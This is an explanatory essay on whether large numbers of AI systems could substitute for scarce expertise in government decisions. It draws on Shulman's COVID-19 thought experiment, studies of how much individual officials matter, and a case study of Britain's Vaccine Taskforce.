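# Could Many AI Systems Substitute for Scarce Human Expertise in Public Decision-Making?

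## The argument and what its terms mean

Governments depend on a fairly small number of experts, such as epidemiologists, economists, engineers, lawyers who understand procurement, and officials who have run a large programme before. These experts take years to train, and governments must compete with other employers for them. Some researchers now argue that artificial intelligence could make up the shortage. They reason that AI systems already do a good deal of skilled mental work and companies have installed millions of the chips that run them, so a government could soon assign something like an expert to every question that lacks one. Public decision-making here covers every stage of a government choice: noticing a problem, analysing it, advising, deciding, carrying out the decision and correcting it later.

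Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the consequences of advanced AI, gave the most detailed example of the idea in a July 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Shulman went through the COVID-19 pandemic, from the years before it to the vaccine campaigns, and asked at each stage what would have gone differently if leaders had had extremely capable and demonstrably honest AI advisers.

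### COVID-19 with AI advisers

The argument begins with preparation. Specialists knew before 2020 that a coronavirus might well cause the next pandemic, because two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had already caused outbreaks. Shulman put the damage from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion and argued that prevention would have been worth as much as $100 billion a year. A one per cent yearly chance of losing $10 trillion has an expected cost of $100 billion a year, though that one per cent is an illustration and not Shulman's figure. Part of the money would have paid for surveillance networks that could identify a new pathogen when the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan.

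Once the outbreak began, local officials in China may have had reason to play it down, because bad news could hurt their careers. An AI adviser to the national leadership would have combined the mixed reports from lower levels of government and forecast how an uncontrolled epidemic might harm the country and the party. Another AI, advising the local official, would have recommended the sensible course for the country as a whole, and the official could have followed it safely by pointing to that advice as justification. Early warning would have left time to stop flights and trace contacts while containment was perhaps still possible.

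In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) developed its own test for the virus, but the test failed in many laboratories. Shulman's adviser would have shown the president how weeks without testing would affect the epidemic and his chances of re-election, and would have urged him to override the agency. It would also have urged far more spending on vaccines. Shulman thought Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for mass production before the trials had finished, deserved at least ten times the money, and that European governments that haggled over vaccine prices lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. For challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to learn quickly whether a vaccine works, the adviser would have listed the obstacles in advance, even a commission taking the weekend off instead of deciding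 three days sooner, and named the change that would remove each one. Shulman thought this could have brought vaccines months earlier.

Much of this has little to do with a shortage of experts. The adviser in Wuhan matters because it protects an official from blame, and the adviser in Washington because it ties public health to an election. The number of experts matters mainly in Shulman's example of a president who wanted faster vaccines. Shulman said the president could not follow all the technology or hire enough trusted experts to push the work along everywhere it might stall. With AI, he said, "a shortage of people and capacity" would no longer be an obstacle.

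Shulman said that the CDC had "prevented anyone else from testing", but the authority to admit tests lay with another agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a review by the US health department's own watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General. Until 29 February 2020 the CDC's test was the only one with an emergency authorisation, and many laboratories did not know that they could apply for their own. The FDA assumed that dozens of public laboratories were running the CDC's test, but learned on 21 February that only seven were. If anything, this helps Shulman's case. The first laboratories had reported faults by 10 February, and the FDA first learned of the shortfall from the media, so an adviser that read everything might have raised the alarm a week earlier. But Shulman left out a drawback of speed,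 which is that some unreliable tests reached the market when the FDA relaxed its rules.

Wiblin objected to Shulman that some things can't be known without experiments, however clever the adviser, and that people distrust even sources with excellent records. He added that politics is a contest for power, in which an opposition party might ask its own AI how to slow the vaccine down. Shulman answered that some people already forecast and analyse such matters better than others, so better answers must be possible. He also said that leaders could act on advice from systems their own allies had audited, without first persuading the whole public. He was more tentative about sabotage, suggesting that voters would punish it if they could see it and that AI might help them see it. These replies make the case plausible but are not evidence for it, and the whole account has the benefit of hindsight.

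### The systems in question

A language model is a program that developers train on an enormous amount of text to predict and produce more of it, and then train further to follow instructions and solve problems. It reads and writes in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Inference means running the trained model, and every token it handles uses some compute, the processing capacity of AI chips. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) points out that a model can often answer a question better if it gets more compute, so the same chips can produce either more answers or better ones. An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, that carries out a task over many steps without a person prompting each one. In late 2026 the strongest systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person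 a day or more. They also prove theorems that specialists had failed to prove for years. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, recounts how OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026. The conjecture concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to hard optimisation problems.

### Five premises

Without the pandemic, the argument comes to this:

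1. Some public decisions go worse than they need to because too few capable people work on them.
2. The compute already installed could supply workers in far greater numbers.
3. Those workers, singly or together, would be as good as the experts who are missing.
4. Governments would use the advice and would be able to act on it.
5. Relying on it would be safe and legitimate.

The conclusion is that AI could substitute for scarce expertise in the economist's sense, meaning that it could replace that expertise without loss of output. The opposite of a substitute is a complement, an input that is useful only alongside another.

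The argument works only if all five premises are true. If a decision went wrong for lack of data, or because a minister had already made up their mind, a million more capable people would not have helped. If the chips could run only a few thousand good AI workers, governments would have to ration them much as they ration experts now. Abundance distinguishes this proposal from an ordinary hiring drive, and it is the point of the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made popular.

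The third premise is more demanding than it may seem, because it depends on how well a system does the missing expert's own work. Bullock and colleagues use the benchmark of an "Expert AGI" (artificial general intelligence), a system that performs at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. A system could meet that benchmark and still be poor at the one task for which a ministry has no expert.

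Good advice can also sit unused. The Welsh Government was told on 5 October 2020 that it needed further restrictions but did not bring in a two-week "firebreak" until 23 October, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*. Bullock and colleagues cite a field evaluation of a fraud detection system in a tax department. The system correctly flagged fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the flags.

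On the fifth premise, Shulman himself raised the awkward case of a government that asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, the company that makes it. Even if the answer were excellent, the government would have good reason to hesitate before following it.

Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80 per cent chance, and treats them as independent, should give the conclusion about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵). In practice the premises are linked, because officials are more likely to use a system that is plainly as good as an expert. How far the premises hold also depends on the task. All five might be true of drafting an impact assessment, while three might be false of declaring a lockdown. The more modest claim that AI makes governments' existing experts more productive can be true even if the third premise is false.

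### Expertise, judgement and capacity

An official who has to decide whether to close schools during an epidemic needs three things, which the British records of 2020 make it possible to separate.

Expertise means performing reliably better than an able generalist on a defined kind of question or task, such as estimating how much school closures would slow COVID-19. SPI-M-O, the group of modellers who advised the UK government on the pandemic, estimated in its *Consensus view on the impact of school closures on COVID-19* (17 March 2020) that closures would cut the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, by 10 to 20 per cent. An epidemic shrinks when this number is below one. The modellers expected it to be near one after the restrictions of 16 March, but could not tell whether it would be above or below. A cut of 10 to 20 per cent from 1.1 would bring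 it to between 0.99 and 0.88, and the epidemic would shrink, but from 1.3 even the larger cut would leave it at 1.04. A generalist would have struggled to produce the estimate, yet the experts could not say whether closures would be enough, because nobody could know in advance how far people would change their habits.

Judgement means choosing well when evidence is incomplete, aims conflict and no one can check the answer beforehand. The *SAGE 17 minutes* (2020) show that a day later SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, concluded that the modelling now supported national school closures and that they would do most good early, though with uncertainty. The official still had to weigh slower transmission against lost schooling and the danger to children whose abuse at home a teacher might have noticed. These have no common unit until somebody decides how much each one counts.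 Even a well-judged choice in March could look doubtful by July 2020, when children's part in spreading the virus looked more limited than scientists had thought, according to a government statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025).

Capacity is the amount of competent work an organisation can finish in the time it has. It depends on staff, data, equipment, premises and settled procedures. The British government did badly on capacity when it closed schools during Covid. BBC News' *One day of planning went into Covid school closures, inquiry hears* reported from the inquiry's hearings that planning for closures started only the day before the decision, because until 16 March ministers had concentrated on keeping schools open. None of the UK's four governments made a detailed impact assessment before closing schools, according to the Children's Rights Alliance for England's *Children in the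 Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report*, a campaign group's briefing on the inquiry's findings.

Shulman's side of the argument looks strongest here. A competent team, human or artificial, could have spent February drafting plans for remote teaching, free meals and children at risk, none of which required a scientific discovery. But nobody had ordered the work. The inquiry's view, quoted by the Children's Rights Alliance for England, was that decision-makers "could and should have commissioned assessments at an earlier stage". Cheap labour makes such work easier to commission, but somebody still has to think of commissioning it.

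### Why the experts are missing

Sometimes no expert yet has the knowledge a decision requires. On 10 February 2020, five weeks before its estimate, SPI-M-O could not say how much effect school closures would have. Its *Consensus view on the impact of mass school closures* (2020) attributes this to how little scientists knew about the virus, including how children transmitted it. The group expected to do better only after several weeks of sustained transmission within the UK. Its members were well placed to answer but lacked observations. AI might shorten such a wait by helping to design studies or read early data from abroad, but that is different from supplying more of the expertise that already exists.

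More often the experts exist but work somewhere else. The CDC assigned its COVID-19 test to a research laboratory with two or three scientists. On 15 January 2020 the lead scientist asked for about 20 more people, mainly from the agency's influenza division, who knew manufacturing, quality control and the approval process. About 13 came, some of them part-time, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023). Staff told the auditors that other units were trying to keep their own teams together. Britain's SAGE had a similar weakness. It met 105 times in two years and relied on scientists who volunteered their time on top of their university jobs. The Government Office for Science (2024), which runs SAGE, conceded that this dependence on goodwill might be a vulnerability in a long emergency.

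The AI argument is strongest for shortages of this sort, but the CDC laboratory also shows a limit. An AI agent could plausibly have drafted the application to the FDA, written the procedures that the laboratory lacked and kept track of unfinished checks (the agency shipped kits before it had completed quality control). For those tasks, it would have substituted for the absent staff. But it could not have supplied laboratory space, which was so short that another CDC laboratory made the test's chemical components and the viral material for checking them during the same period, against its usual practice. An FDA official who inspected the site blamed contamination during manufacture, though the CDC's own analysis never settled the cause. Better paperwork complements clean laboratory space, so beyond some point more paperwork adds nothing without more space.

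Expertise can also be scarce when experts exist, perhaps within reach, but leaders cannot tell who they are. Shulman's example is the belief that vaccine development could go far faster than ever before. People who understood the technology deeply were more likely to hold it, he said, but politicians could not easily distinguish them from others who reasoned, with equal confidence, that vaccine trials had always been slow. Adding advisers does not solve this problem and may make it worse, because a minister who cannot choose between five experts is unlikely to do better with five thousand. A track record that outsiders can check would help. Shulman assumes his advisers have one, so this form of scarcity does not arise in his case.

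### Analysing, advising and deciding

An AI system could take any of three roles in the school decision. It could analyse, as SPI-M-O did when it estimated the cut in transmission. It could advise, as SAGE did, by combining the analyses into something a minister can use. Or it could decide. The Government Office for Science firmly distinguished advising from deciding. Its scientists were there to inform elected politicians, who had to balance science against economic, legal and ethical considerations, and the slogan "following the science" obscured the fact that the choice was the politicians'.

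Advising is hard to separate from deciding, because advisers need to know what a decision is meant to achieve. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that SAGE gave high-quality advice, but that the government's failure to state its objectives clearly limited the advice's effect. An AI adviser would face the same problem. It could ask ministers to clarify their objectives or it could assume an objective, but if it assumed one, part of the decision would pass to whoever built or instructed the system.

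Bullock and colleagues draw a related distinction between politics, which concerns who decides and who makes the rules, and administration, which covers the choices and actions of government bodies. They expect advanced AI to change both, partly by automating decisions now left to individual officials' discretion. This transfer can happen without any minister announcing it. Shulman's official in Wuhan is formally free to reject the machine's advice, but the machine in effect makes the decision because following its advice is safe and departing from it would be hard to defend.

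## How much capable individuals change what governments achieve

The first premise, that some public decisions suffer from a shortage of capable people, assumes that such people make a difference in government. But rules, budgets and old habits could matter so much that an office performs about the same whoever works in it. It is also easy to overestimate the effect of able officials, because they often work in well-run offices and get the credit for how those offices perform.

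Economists separate a person's effect from the organisation's by following people who change jobs. If prices fall whenever a certain buyer arrives at a school, hospital or ministry, the buyer is probably the cause, whereas if prices stay the same whoever does the buying, the organisation is the cause. With enough moves, a statistical model can estimate a separate effect for every person and every organisation. The method fails if moves depend on performance, for instance if an agency sends its best managers to offices that were already improving, so careful studies also check performance before each move.

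### Buyers and office managers

The largest study of this kind, Best, Hjort and Szakonyi's *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, examined how much of the difference in what Russian public bodies pay for the same item depends on who buys it. The researchers took 16 million purchases from 2011 to 2016, kept to off-the-shelf goods, and sorted these into narrow categories using the wording of the contracts. The buyer's job is easy to define for such goods: follow the rules and pay as little as possible. The average buyer worked with about five organisations, and the average organisation with about five buyers, so the researchers could observe 65,000 switches from one buyer to another within an organisation.

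Organisations that switched from a buyer in the worst quarter of buyers to one in the best quarter paid 18 per cent less on average. Prices had not been falling before the switch, and they rose by a similar amount when organisations switched from one of the best buyers to one of the worst.

In the study's best-known result, buyers and organisations together account for 39 per cent of the variation in prices. The share is 21 per cent for individual buyers and 26 per cent for organisations. These don't add up to 39 because all three figures are shares of the standard deviation, which measures how widely prices spread around their average. Most studies report shares of the variance, which is the standard deviation squared. On that scale, the joint share is about 15 per cent and individual buyers' share is about 4 per cent.

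Best and colleagues estimate that bringing the worst quarter of buyers up to the 75th percentile would save 4.6 per cent of spending, or about $4 billion a year on a budget of $86 billion. Doing the same for the organisations as well would save 13.9 per cent (the paper's introduction gives 12 per cent).

Good buyers differed mostly in attracting more bidders. They also filled in product names and codes correctly more often, and had more experience. In one weaker purchase, of winter boots for an orphanage in Saratov, the buyer disqualified a firm for leaving the height of the sole and heel out of its application. Only two bids came in, and the orphanage paid nearly the maximum price. Measures of regional corruption predicted very little. Buyers who paid less also tended to have fewer delays, overruns and complaints, so low prices did not come at the expense of quality.

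Managers' work is harder to measure, but *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector* (Fenizia, 2022) studies an agency that counts nearly everything its staff do. Italy's social security agency, INPS, processes claims for pensions, unemployment insurance and disability benefits. It weights each type of claim by the time it should take, so Fenizia can add up each office's work and divide it by the number of staff. The data cover 494 offices and 851 managers between 2011 and 2017. An anti-corruption law requires managers of the main offices to move every five years, which helps separate their effect from that of the office.

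A manager one standard deviation better than another raised output per worker by 10 per cent. If talent follows a bell curve, a manager one standard deviation above average is better than about 84 per cent of their colleagues. Lasting features of the offices explained 29 per cent of the variance in productivity, about three times the 9 per cent explained by managers.

The better managers achieved this gain mostly by getting the same work done with fewer people. They could hardly hire or fire anyone, but older workers tended to retire soon after a better manager arrived. Fenizia suggests, from anecdotal accounts, that the new managers gave prestigious and better-paid tasks to more productive junior staff, and some senior staff then chose to leave. Eighteen months after a manager about one standard deviation better took over, the office had 4.9 per cent fewer staff. Its total output was only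 1.7 per cent higher, a rise too small to distinguish from zero. The agency's index of speed and accuracy did not fall. The gain therefore matters more to taxpayers than to people waiting for a pension.

### One office, from average to excellent

An average main office of INPS has 115 staff. If the agency replaced an average manager there with someone two standard deviations better, Fenizia estimates that productivity would rise by 20 per cent. About one manager in 44 is that good, if talent follows a bell curve. If all the staff stayed, the office would do as much work as 138 people under an average manager (115 × 1.2), the equivalent of adding 23 workers.

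In practice, some staff leave. If the effects measured after real takeovers are doubled, staff numbers fall by 9.8 per cent, to about 104 people, and output rises by 3.4 per cent. Output per worker then rises by about 15 per cent (1.034 ÷ 0.902 = 1.146). This is below 20 per cent partly because imprecise estimates of each manager's talent pull the measured effect of a takeover towards zero. The office saves about 11 salaries and handles slightly more claims, or perhaps no more.

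The agency could not do this everywhere, because it has few excellent managers, so Fenizia calculated the effects of more feasible changes. Replacing the worst fifth of managers with ones of median ability would raise total output by 2.9 per cent. Reassigning the existing managers so that the best ran the largest and most productive offices would raise it by at least 6.9 per cent, without any new appointments. INPS had tended to put its better managers in its less productive offices. In this agency, at least, poor allocation of managers reduced output more than a shortage of good ones did.

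### Hospital chiefs in Chile and England

In 2003, Chile passed a law that tried to bring more capable people into senior public posts. Officials who had been chosen privately would now be chosen through open competitions, in which an outside recruitment firm graded the candidates and a committee drew up a shortlist of three. The law also raised the pay of public hospital chiefs by about 25 per cent. Hospitals adopted the system at different times, so Muñoz and Otero (2025), in *Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, could compare each of the 88 adopters with hospitals that had not yet adopted it or never did. In the three years after adoption, deaths in hospital fell by about 8 per cent, from 2.58 to 2.37 per 100 patients. In a hospital with 6,000 patients a year, that would be about 13 fewer deaths a year.

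The new chiefs had little room to reduce deaths by turning away the sickest patients, because under Chilean rules patients go where their local clinic refers them. Muñoz and Otero also found that the patients' age, sex, insurance and diagnoses predicted no fall in deaths, and that deaths did not rise at home or in neighbouring hospitals.

The evidence suggests that deaths fell because the reform changed who got the job, more than because higher pay made chiefs work harder. In the few hospitals where the new process reappointed the existing chief, performance did not improve. A later pay rise for doctors who served as chiefs also had no visible effect. The researchers followed chiefs who ran more than one hospital to estimate how good each one was. They found that the reform raised the quality of those appointed by enough to explain a 5.5 per cent fall in deaths, about two thirds of the total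 fall.

Before the reform, 99 per cent of hospital chiefs were doctors. Afterwards many more chiefs, including many of the doctors, had studied management, and deaths fell mainly under these chiefs. Among chiefs with management training, doctors did as well as non-doctors. The study doesn't show whether the training helped or better managers are more likely to seek it out. Either way, the hospitals lacked people who could run them, not medical knowledge at the top. One change under the new chiefs was that fewer doctors left.

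The evidence from English hospitals is much less encouraging. From the 1990s the National Health Service (NHS) gave hospital boards more freedom, set them public targets and let them pay their directors more. *The Role of Top Managers in the Public Sector* (Janke, Propper and Sadun, 2019) followed chief executives and other directors as they moved between hospitals from 2000 to 2014. It measured finances, waiting times, the share of operations done without an overnight stay, length of stay, infections with the resistant bacterium MRSA, and staff satisfaction. Directors explained between 1 and 9 per cent of the variance, depending on the measure, while the hospitals themselves explained between 22 and 74 per cent.

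These shares alone would not set England apart, since Italian managers explained only 9 per cent. The more damaging result is that a director's success at one hospital barely predicted success at the next, although it should if some directors are simply better. The correlation was almost exactly zero for hospital finances and only 0.14 for MRSA, the measure where it was highest. For chief executives alone, Janke and colleagues found no reliable link on any measure. Directors' pay was more consistent from one hospital to the next, with a correlation of 0.52, so hospital boards were paying some directors consistently more than others without getting consistently better results.

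Part of the reason may be that directors stayed only 3.7 years on average, in organisations with about 4,500 employees. Those who stayed longer had better results on finances and staff satisfaction, although hospitals that are doing well may also be more willing to keep their directors. The best directors might have moved to the most troubled hospitals, which would hide their talent, but the researchers found little sign of this. If anything, the better directors went to more prestigious hospitals.

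The two hospital studies conflict less than they seem to. The English study did not examine death rates, so it can't rule out an effect like Chile's. More importantly, the English reforms gave more money and freedom to much the same group of people, most of whom had joined the NHS early in their careers, while the Chilean reform brought in different people. Muñoz and Otero note that only about a quarter of NHS chief executives had postgraduate training in management, close to the Chilean figure before the reform. Still, the English result suggests that findings from a claims office may not apply to a large hospital, where many more things affect the outcome and a new chief controls few of them directly.

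### National leaders

A head of government affects more than any hospital chief but is much harder to study. Leaders often lose office because the economy is doing badly, so a recovery under the next leader may have nothing to do with the change. Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem in *Do Leaders Matter?* by studying only leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of these deaths doesn't depend on the economy. They found 57 such deaths between 1945 and 2000 with enough data, and compared economic growth in the five years before and after each one.

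Some of the changes were large. China's income per person grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9 per cent afterwards. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel and then grew by 2.4 per cent. But these are selected cases, and growth is erratic in many countries even when the leader stays the same. On average, growth did not rise or fall after a leader's death, because a good leader's successor is likely to be worse and a bad leader's successor better. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether the changes, in either direction, were larger than each country's usual swings.

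They summarised this in a ratio, *J*, which would be about 1 if leaders had no effect. In their model,

*J* = 1 + *T*θ²(1 − ρ) / σ²

where *T* is the number of years on each side of the death, σ is the usual yearly swing in growth, ρ is how closely successive leaders resemble each other, and θ is how much growth changes with one standard deviation of leader quality. They found a *J* of 1.312. With *T* at 5, σ at 6 percentage points and ρ at zero, θ comes to about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. Over ten years, that would leave a country about 16 per cent richer.

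The effect came from autocracies, where it was 2.1 points. The researchers detected none in democracies. Among autocracies, the effect was strong where there were no political parties and absent where there were some. A leader's ability seems to matter most when nobody can stop the leader, but that freedom also lets a bad leader do more harm, so talent alone may not be a reliable way to improve government.

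*Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) accepts that leaders matter in general but finds that it is usually impossible to tell which ones do. Of about 650 leaders who served at least three years, only about 45 had an effect on growth that was statistically distinguishable from zero. Seretse Khama of Botswana ranked first, but the list omitted several famous leaders and included several obscure ones. Autocrats were no more common among the 45 than democrats, because growth is more erratic in autocracies, which makes a leader's effect harder to detect.

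In the simulations that Easterly and Pennings ran to test their method, yearly growth swings by about 5 percentage points for reasons unconnected with the leader. Over a four-year term, these swings average out to about 2.5 points (5 ÷ √4), still well above the 1.5 points that separate a good leader from an average one. Average growth during a leader's time in office was such a bad guide that it was more accurate to assume all leaders were equally good. A country could therefore have had an excellent leader without being able to show it. This is compatible with Jones and Olken's result, because a pattern can be clear across 57 deaths even if it can't be seen in any one of them.

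The same difficulty affects experts of every kind. A Russian buyer makes many purchases of similar goods, so the buyer's skill soon shows in the prices paid, whereas a finance minister may face only one banking crisis in a career. Governments can identify talent by its results when the same task recurs often, but the hard questions on which they are supposed to be short of experts rarely come up that often.

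### Better people and more people

The studies provide strong evidence that some people in government achieve much more than others in the same post. But each estimate comes from one person replacing another, so a government may not gain as much by adding capable people to its existing staff. When a better manager took over an Italian office, the previous one left, whereas an additional expert, human or artificial, normally joins an organisation where the weak manager is still in charge.

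Most of the people in these studies also had authority, whereas an adviser can only recommend. A Russian buyer could admit or reject bidders, an Italian manager could reassign work, and a Chilean hospital chief ran the staff and the budget. A very good adviser might have told the buyer in Saratov that the height of a boot's heel was no reason to lose a bidder, but the orphanage would have saved money only if the buyer had agreed. Experiments on whether officials adopt evidence test this step more directly than any study of managers can. The difference between advising and deciding is even greater with national leaders. China's growth changed after Mao died and others took power, and the data contain no evidence that more economists would have changed it while he was alive.

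None of the studies tested what happens when an office simply gets more staff. The Italian study comes closest, but it covers the reverse case, in which offices lost nearly 5 per cent of their workers without processing fewer claims. The workers who left were mainly older staff who had lost their better tasks, and the new manager was reorganising the work at the same time, so the result does not establish that the agency had too many people. The offices also had a backlog equal to about 80 per cent of the claims that arrive in a quarter, so additional good workers would have had plenty to do. The result shows that headcount is a poor measure of capacity, but it does not rule out that competent extra help would be useful.

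The Russian data offer some support for the AI argument. Several things that good buyers did, such as writing accurate specifications and finding more potential bidders, are tasks an AI assistant could do for every buyer in the country. The study shows only that these habits are associated with low prices, not that they cause them, but it also includes a case in which weak buyers did better without being replaced. For part of each year, a seller who won an auction with a foreign-made product against Russian-made ones was paid only 85 per cent of the bid. This encouraged more local firms to compete, especially where an ineffective buyer had been deterring bidders. Best and colleagues estimate that this preference for Russian goods cut prices by 12 per cent under the least effective quarter of buyers and by 0.7 per cent under the most effective. Better procedures can therefore make up for some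 missing talent. However, buyers had to apply the preference, while they might ignore an assistant's suggestions.

Supporters can also point out that software, unlike the Italian agency's excellent managers, is not scarce. If a system could do what the best managers do, the agency could use it in all 494 offices at once, and the 20 per cent gain from the worked example would no longer be limited to one office. However, those managers took good tasks away from senior colleagues and gave them to junior ones. A system could work out who should do what, but someone with authority over the staff would still have to tell them and face the consequences.

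The premise is also about harder questions than this evidence covers, such as whether to close schools in an epidemic, where the result may take years to appear and people disagree about what would count as a good one. Economists can study buyers, claims offices and hospitals because prices, claims and deaths are easy to count. Capable people may matter even more on the harder questions, because there is less routine to fall back on, or less, because politics and luck decide more. The evidence on such questions consists mostly of individual cases, such as Britain's Vaccine Taskforce, in which a government gave a few specialists an urgent problem and unusual freedom to solve it.

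## Small expert teams that changed policy, and some that failed

### Britain's Vaccine Taskforce

In January 2020 Patrick Vallance, the British government's chief scientific adviser, suggested to colleagues that a messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccine might suit the coronavirus. Such vaccines carry genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a piece of the virus, and no regulator had approved one. By March he thought the health department was too busy to lead the search for a vaccine. On 24 March he asked Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, over WhatsApp to back a separate team, and Cummings agreed, according to *Witness Statement of Alexandra Jones* (Jones, 2025). Jones, a director in the business department, built the first version of the Vaccine Taskforce from civil servants and a board of outside advisers.

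One of those advisers was Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who had spent about 30 years investing in new drugs. In April she warned Vallance that universities were negotiating their own manufacturing deals without people who knew how to make medicines at scale. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, put her in charge in May. By her account to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the first civil service team had little expertise in the pharmaceutical industry, little knowledge of recent advances in vaccines and no close relationships with vaccine companies. It had also handed the survey of possible vaccines to a management consultancy with no specialist knowledge of them. Bingham took that work back. Jones is less critical of the early months but agrees that the team needed more in-house specialists.

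Bingham's deputy, Clive Dix, had led two biotech companies she had backed. Ian McCubbin, a specialist in making advanced medicines, took charge of manufacturing, and Steve Bates came from the industry's trade association. The other seven members of the steering group came from public bodies, although several had worked in business earlier. They included a lawyer who negotiated the contracts, a former diplomat, England's deputy chief medical officer and two managers from the defence ministry. By December 2020 the Taskforce had the equivalent of about 202 full-time staff, of whom 80 came from outside the civil service, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020).

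### What the specialists decided

About 190 vaccines were in development around the world. The Taskforce ruled out any that could not enter clinical trials in 2020, which left about 50. It cut these to 23 based on the likely immune response and whether the company could deliver, and began detailed checks with 12. Dix's team asked whether each vaccine was likely to be safe, whether it would work and win approval, and whether its maker could produce it quickly in large amounts.

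The Taskforce bought several types of vaccine because any one of them would probably fail. The business case gave each vaccine a 5 to 10 per cent chance of proving safe and effective. If seven vaccines each have an independent 10 per cent chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent. At 5 per cent each, it is about 30 per cent.

The regulator eventually approved all seven. If the estimates had been right and the vaccines' chances of success independent, the probability of that would have been less than one in ten million. The specialists may have chosen very well, but they had also been too pessimistic, and most of the vaccines targeted the same protein on the surface of the virus, so one success made others likely. Buying several types was sensible either way, because a spare vaccine cost far less than another lockdown.

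The team's knowledge had a clearer effect on when vaccines arrived. In the summer of 2020 the American company Moderna wanted several hundred million dollars in advance, and some in government expected to pay. Dix concluded that Britain would get no useful quantity before the middle of 2021, because Moderna would supply the United States first and had never distributed a product internationally. The Taskforce waited until autumn and ordered only 7 million doses. Britain gave its first Moderna injections in April 2021. The Taskforce had more confidence in Pfizer and BioNTech, whose mRNA vaccine was the first to be approved, on 2 December 2020.

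Britain also had to persuade companies to take it seriously, because it planned at first to vaccinate about 30 million people, a small order compared with those of the United States or the European Union. The Taskforce therefore offered help with manufacturing, a national register of volunteers for trials and early discussions with the medicines regulator, which reviewed data as they came in instead of waiting for a complete application.

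### Costs and results

By 8 December 2020 the government had signed contracts with five suppliers for 267 million doses, at an expected cost of £2.9 billion. It had agreed to pay £914 million of this before any approval, and only one of the five contracts promised a full refund if the vaccine failed. The National Audit Office put the cost of running the Taskforce at £91 million up to 2022–23, about 1.5 per cent of the £6.2 billion the business department then expected to spend on vaccines and manufacturing.

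The National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022) reports that the Taskforce had spent £3.3 billion by the end of October 2021. It also cites an official estimate that vaccination had prevented up to 128,000 deaths by September 2021. The Taskforce can't take credit for all of these, because health workers gave the injections, companies developed the vaccines, and Britain would have bought some vaccines without Bingham. But the Taskforce plausibly helped Britain get vaccines sooner.

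It is hard to say how much time the Taskforce saved. The UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* compares a British deal with Pfizer on 20 July 2020 with an EU deal on 11 November, a lead of almost four months. But the July agreement was not binding, and Britain signed the contract in October. EU countries began vaccinating less than three weeks after Britain. By the end of March 2021, though, Britain had given roughly three times as many doses per person as the EU. Much of that supply was the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine, and Oxford and AstraZeneca had agreed the outline of their deal, including 100 million doses for Britain, before Bingham took over.

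### Knowledge, contacts, a mandate and procedure

Knowledge of the industry guided the choice between Moderna and Pfizer. It also helped when the first estimates of AstraZeneca's output proved far too high, because McCubbin's team understood why a process that works in a laboratory may yield much less in a factory. The broader scientific bets needed fewer people. Vallance had seen the promise of mRNA months before the Taskforce existed.

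Contacts gave the team information that was not public. Bingham first approached Sean Marett, BioNTech's chief commercial officer, because she had invested in an earlier company of his. She told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that her colleagues found BioNTech and Pfizer open about their plans, while Moderna was reluctant to give details of its manufacturing. A stranger with the same training might have waited longer for answers to the same questions. These contacts also created a risk of favouritism. By December 2020, 38 people in the Taskforce had declared at least one conflict of interest, and Bingham's firm had agreed not to invest in companies making COVID-19 vaccines.

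Bingham took the job on condition that she reported directly to the prime minister. In oral evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), she described "open warfare" between the business and health departments and said the prime minister's authority had been "worth its weight in gold". When some critics inside government questioned her team's competence in June 2020, she asked Richard Sykes, a former head of the drug company GSK, to review its work. His praise helped partly because ministers knew who he was.

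The Taskforce followed normal procedure more closely than its reputation suggests. Each purchase still needed a full business case, and ministers still decided. But the department's investment committee took seven to nine days instead of four weeks, and ministers from four departments met as a single panel to approve the largest deals. In the UK government's *UK Vaccine Taskforce 2020*, Sykes called it "inconceivable" that the Taskforce could have secured its vaccines without a protected budget and its own route to ministerial approval.

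Much of the remaining procedure was paperwork. Bingham counted about 30 business cases, often more than 100 pages long. None had a section on the science, and the main one estimated the economic benefits at between £10 billion and £200 billion. AI could draft such documents in an afternoon, although the Taskforce would have gained more from needing fewer of them. The Treasury took from June to 11 September to approve the overall budget. Bingham protested at the time but later said the wait had not delayed the work, because the binding contracts came afterwards.

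Freedom from procedure evidently does not produce good purchases on its own. Officials buying masks and gowns in the same pandemic could also skip the usual competition between suppliers, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Failures and systemic flaws left frontline workers without adequate PPE* (2026) describes terrible results, with billions wasted.

The Taskforce's specialists did very well with vaccines, but they could not make ministers want other products. The Taskforce wanted long-acting antibodies for people whose immune systems could not respond to a vaccine. It reached an outline agreement for one such product, Evusheld, but the government never bought it. A lawyer for clinically vulnerable families reminded the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that Dix had seen less enthusiasm for treatments than for vaccines, particularly for buying antiviral drugs.

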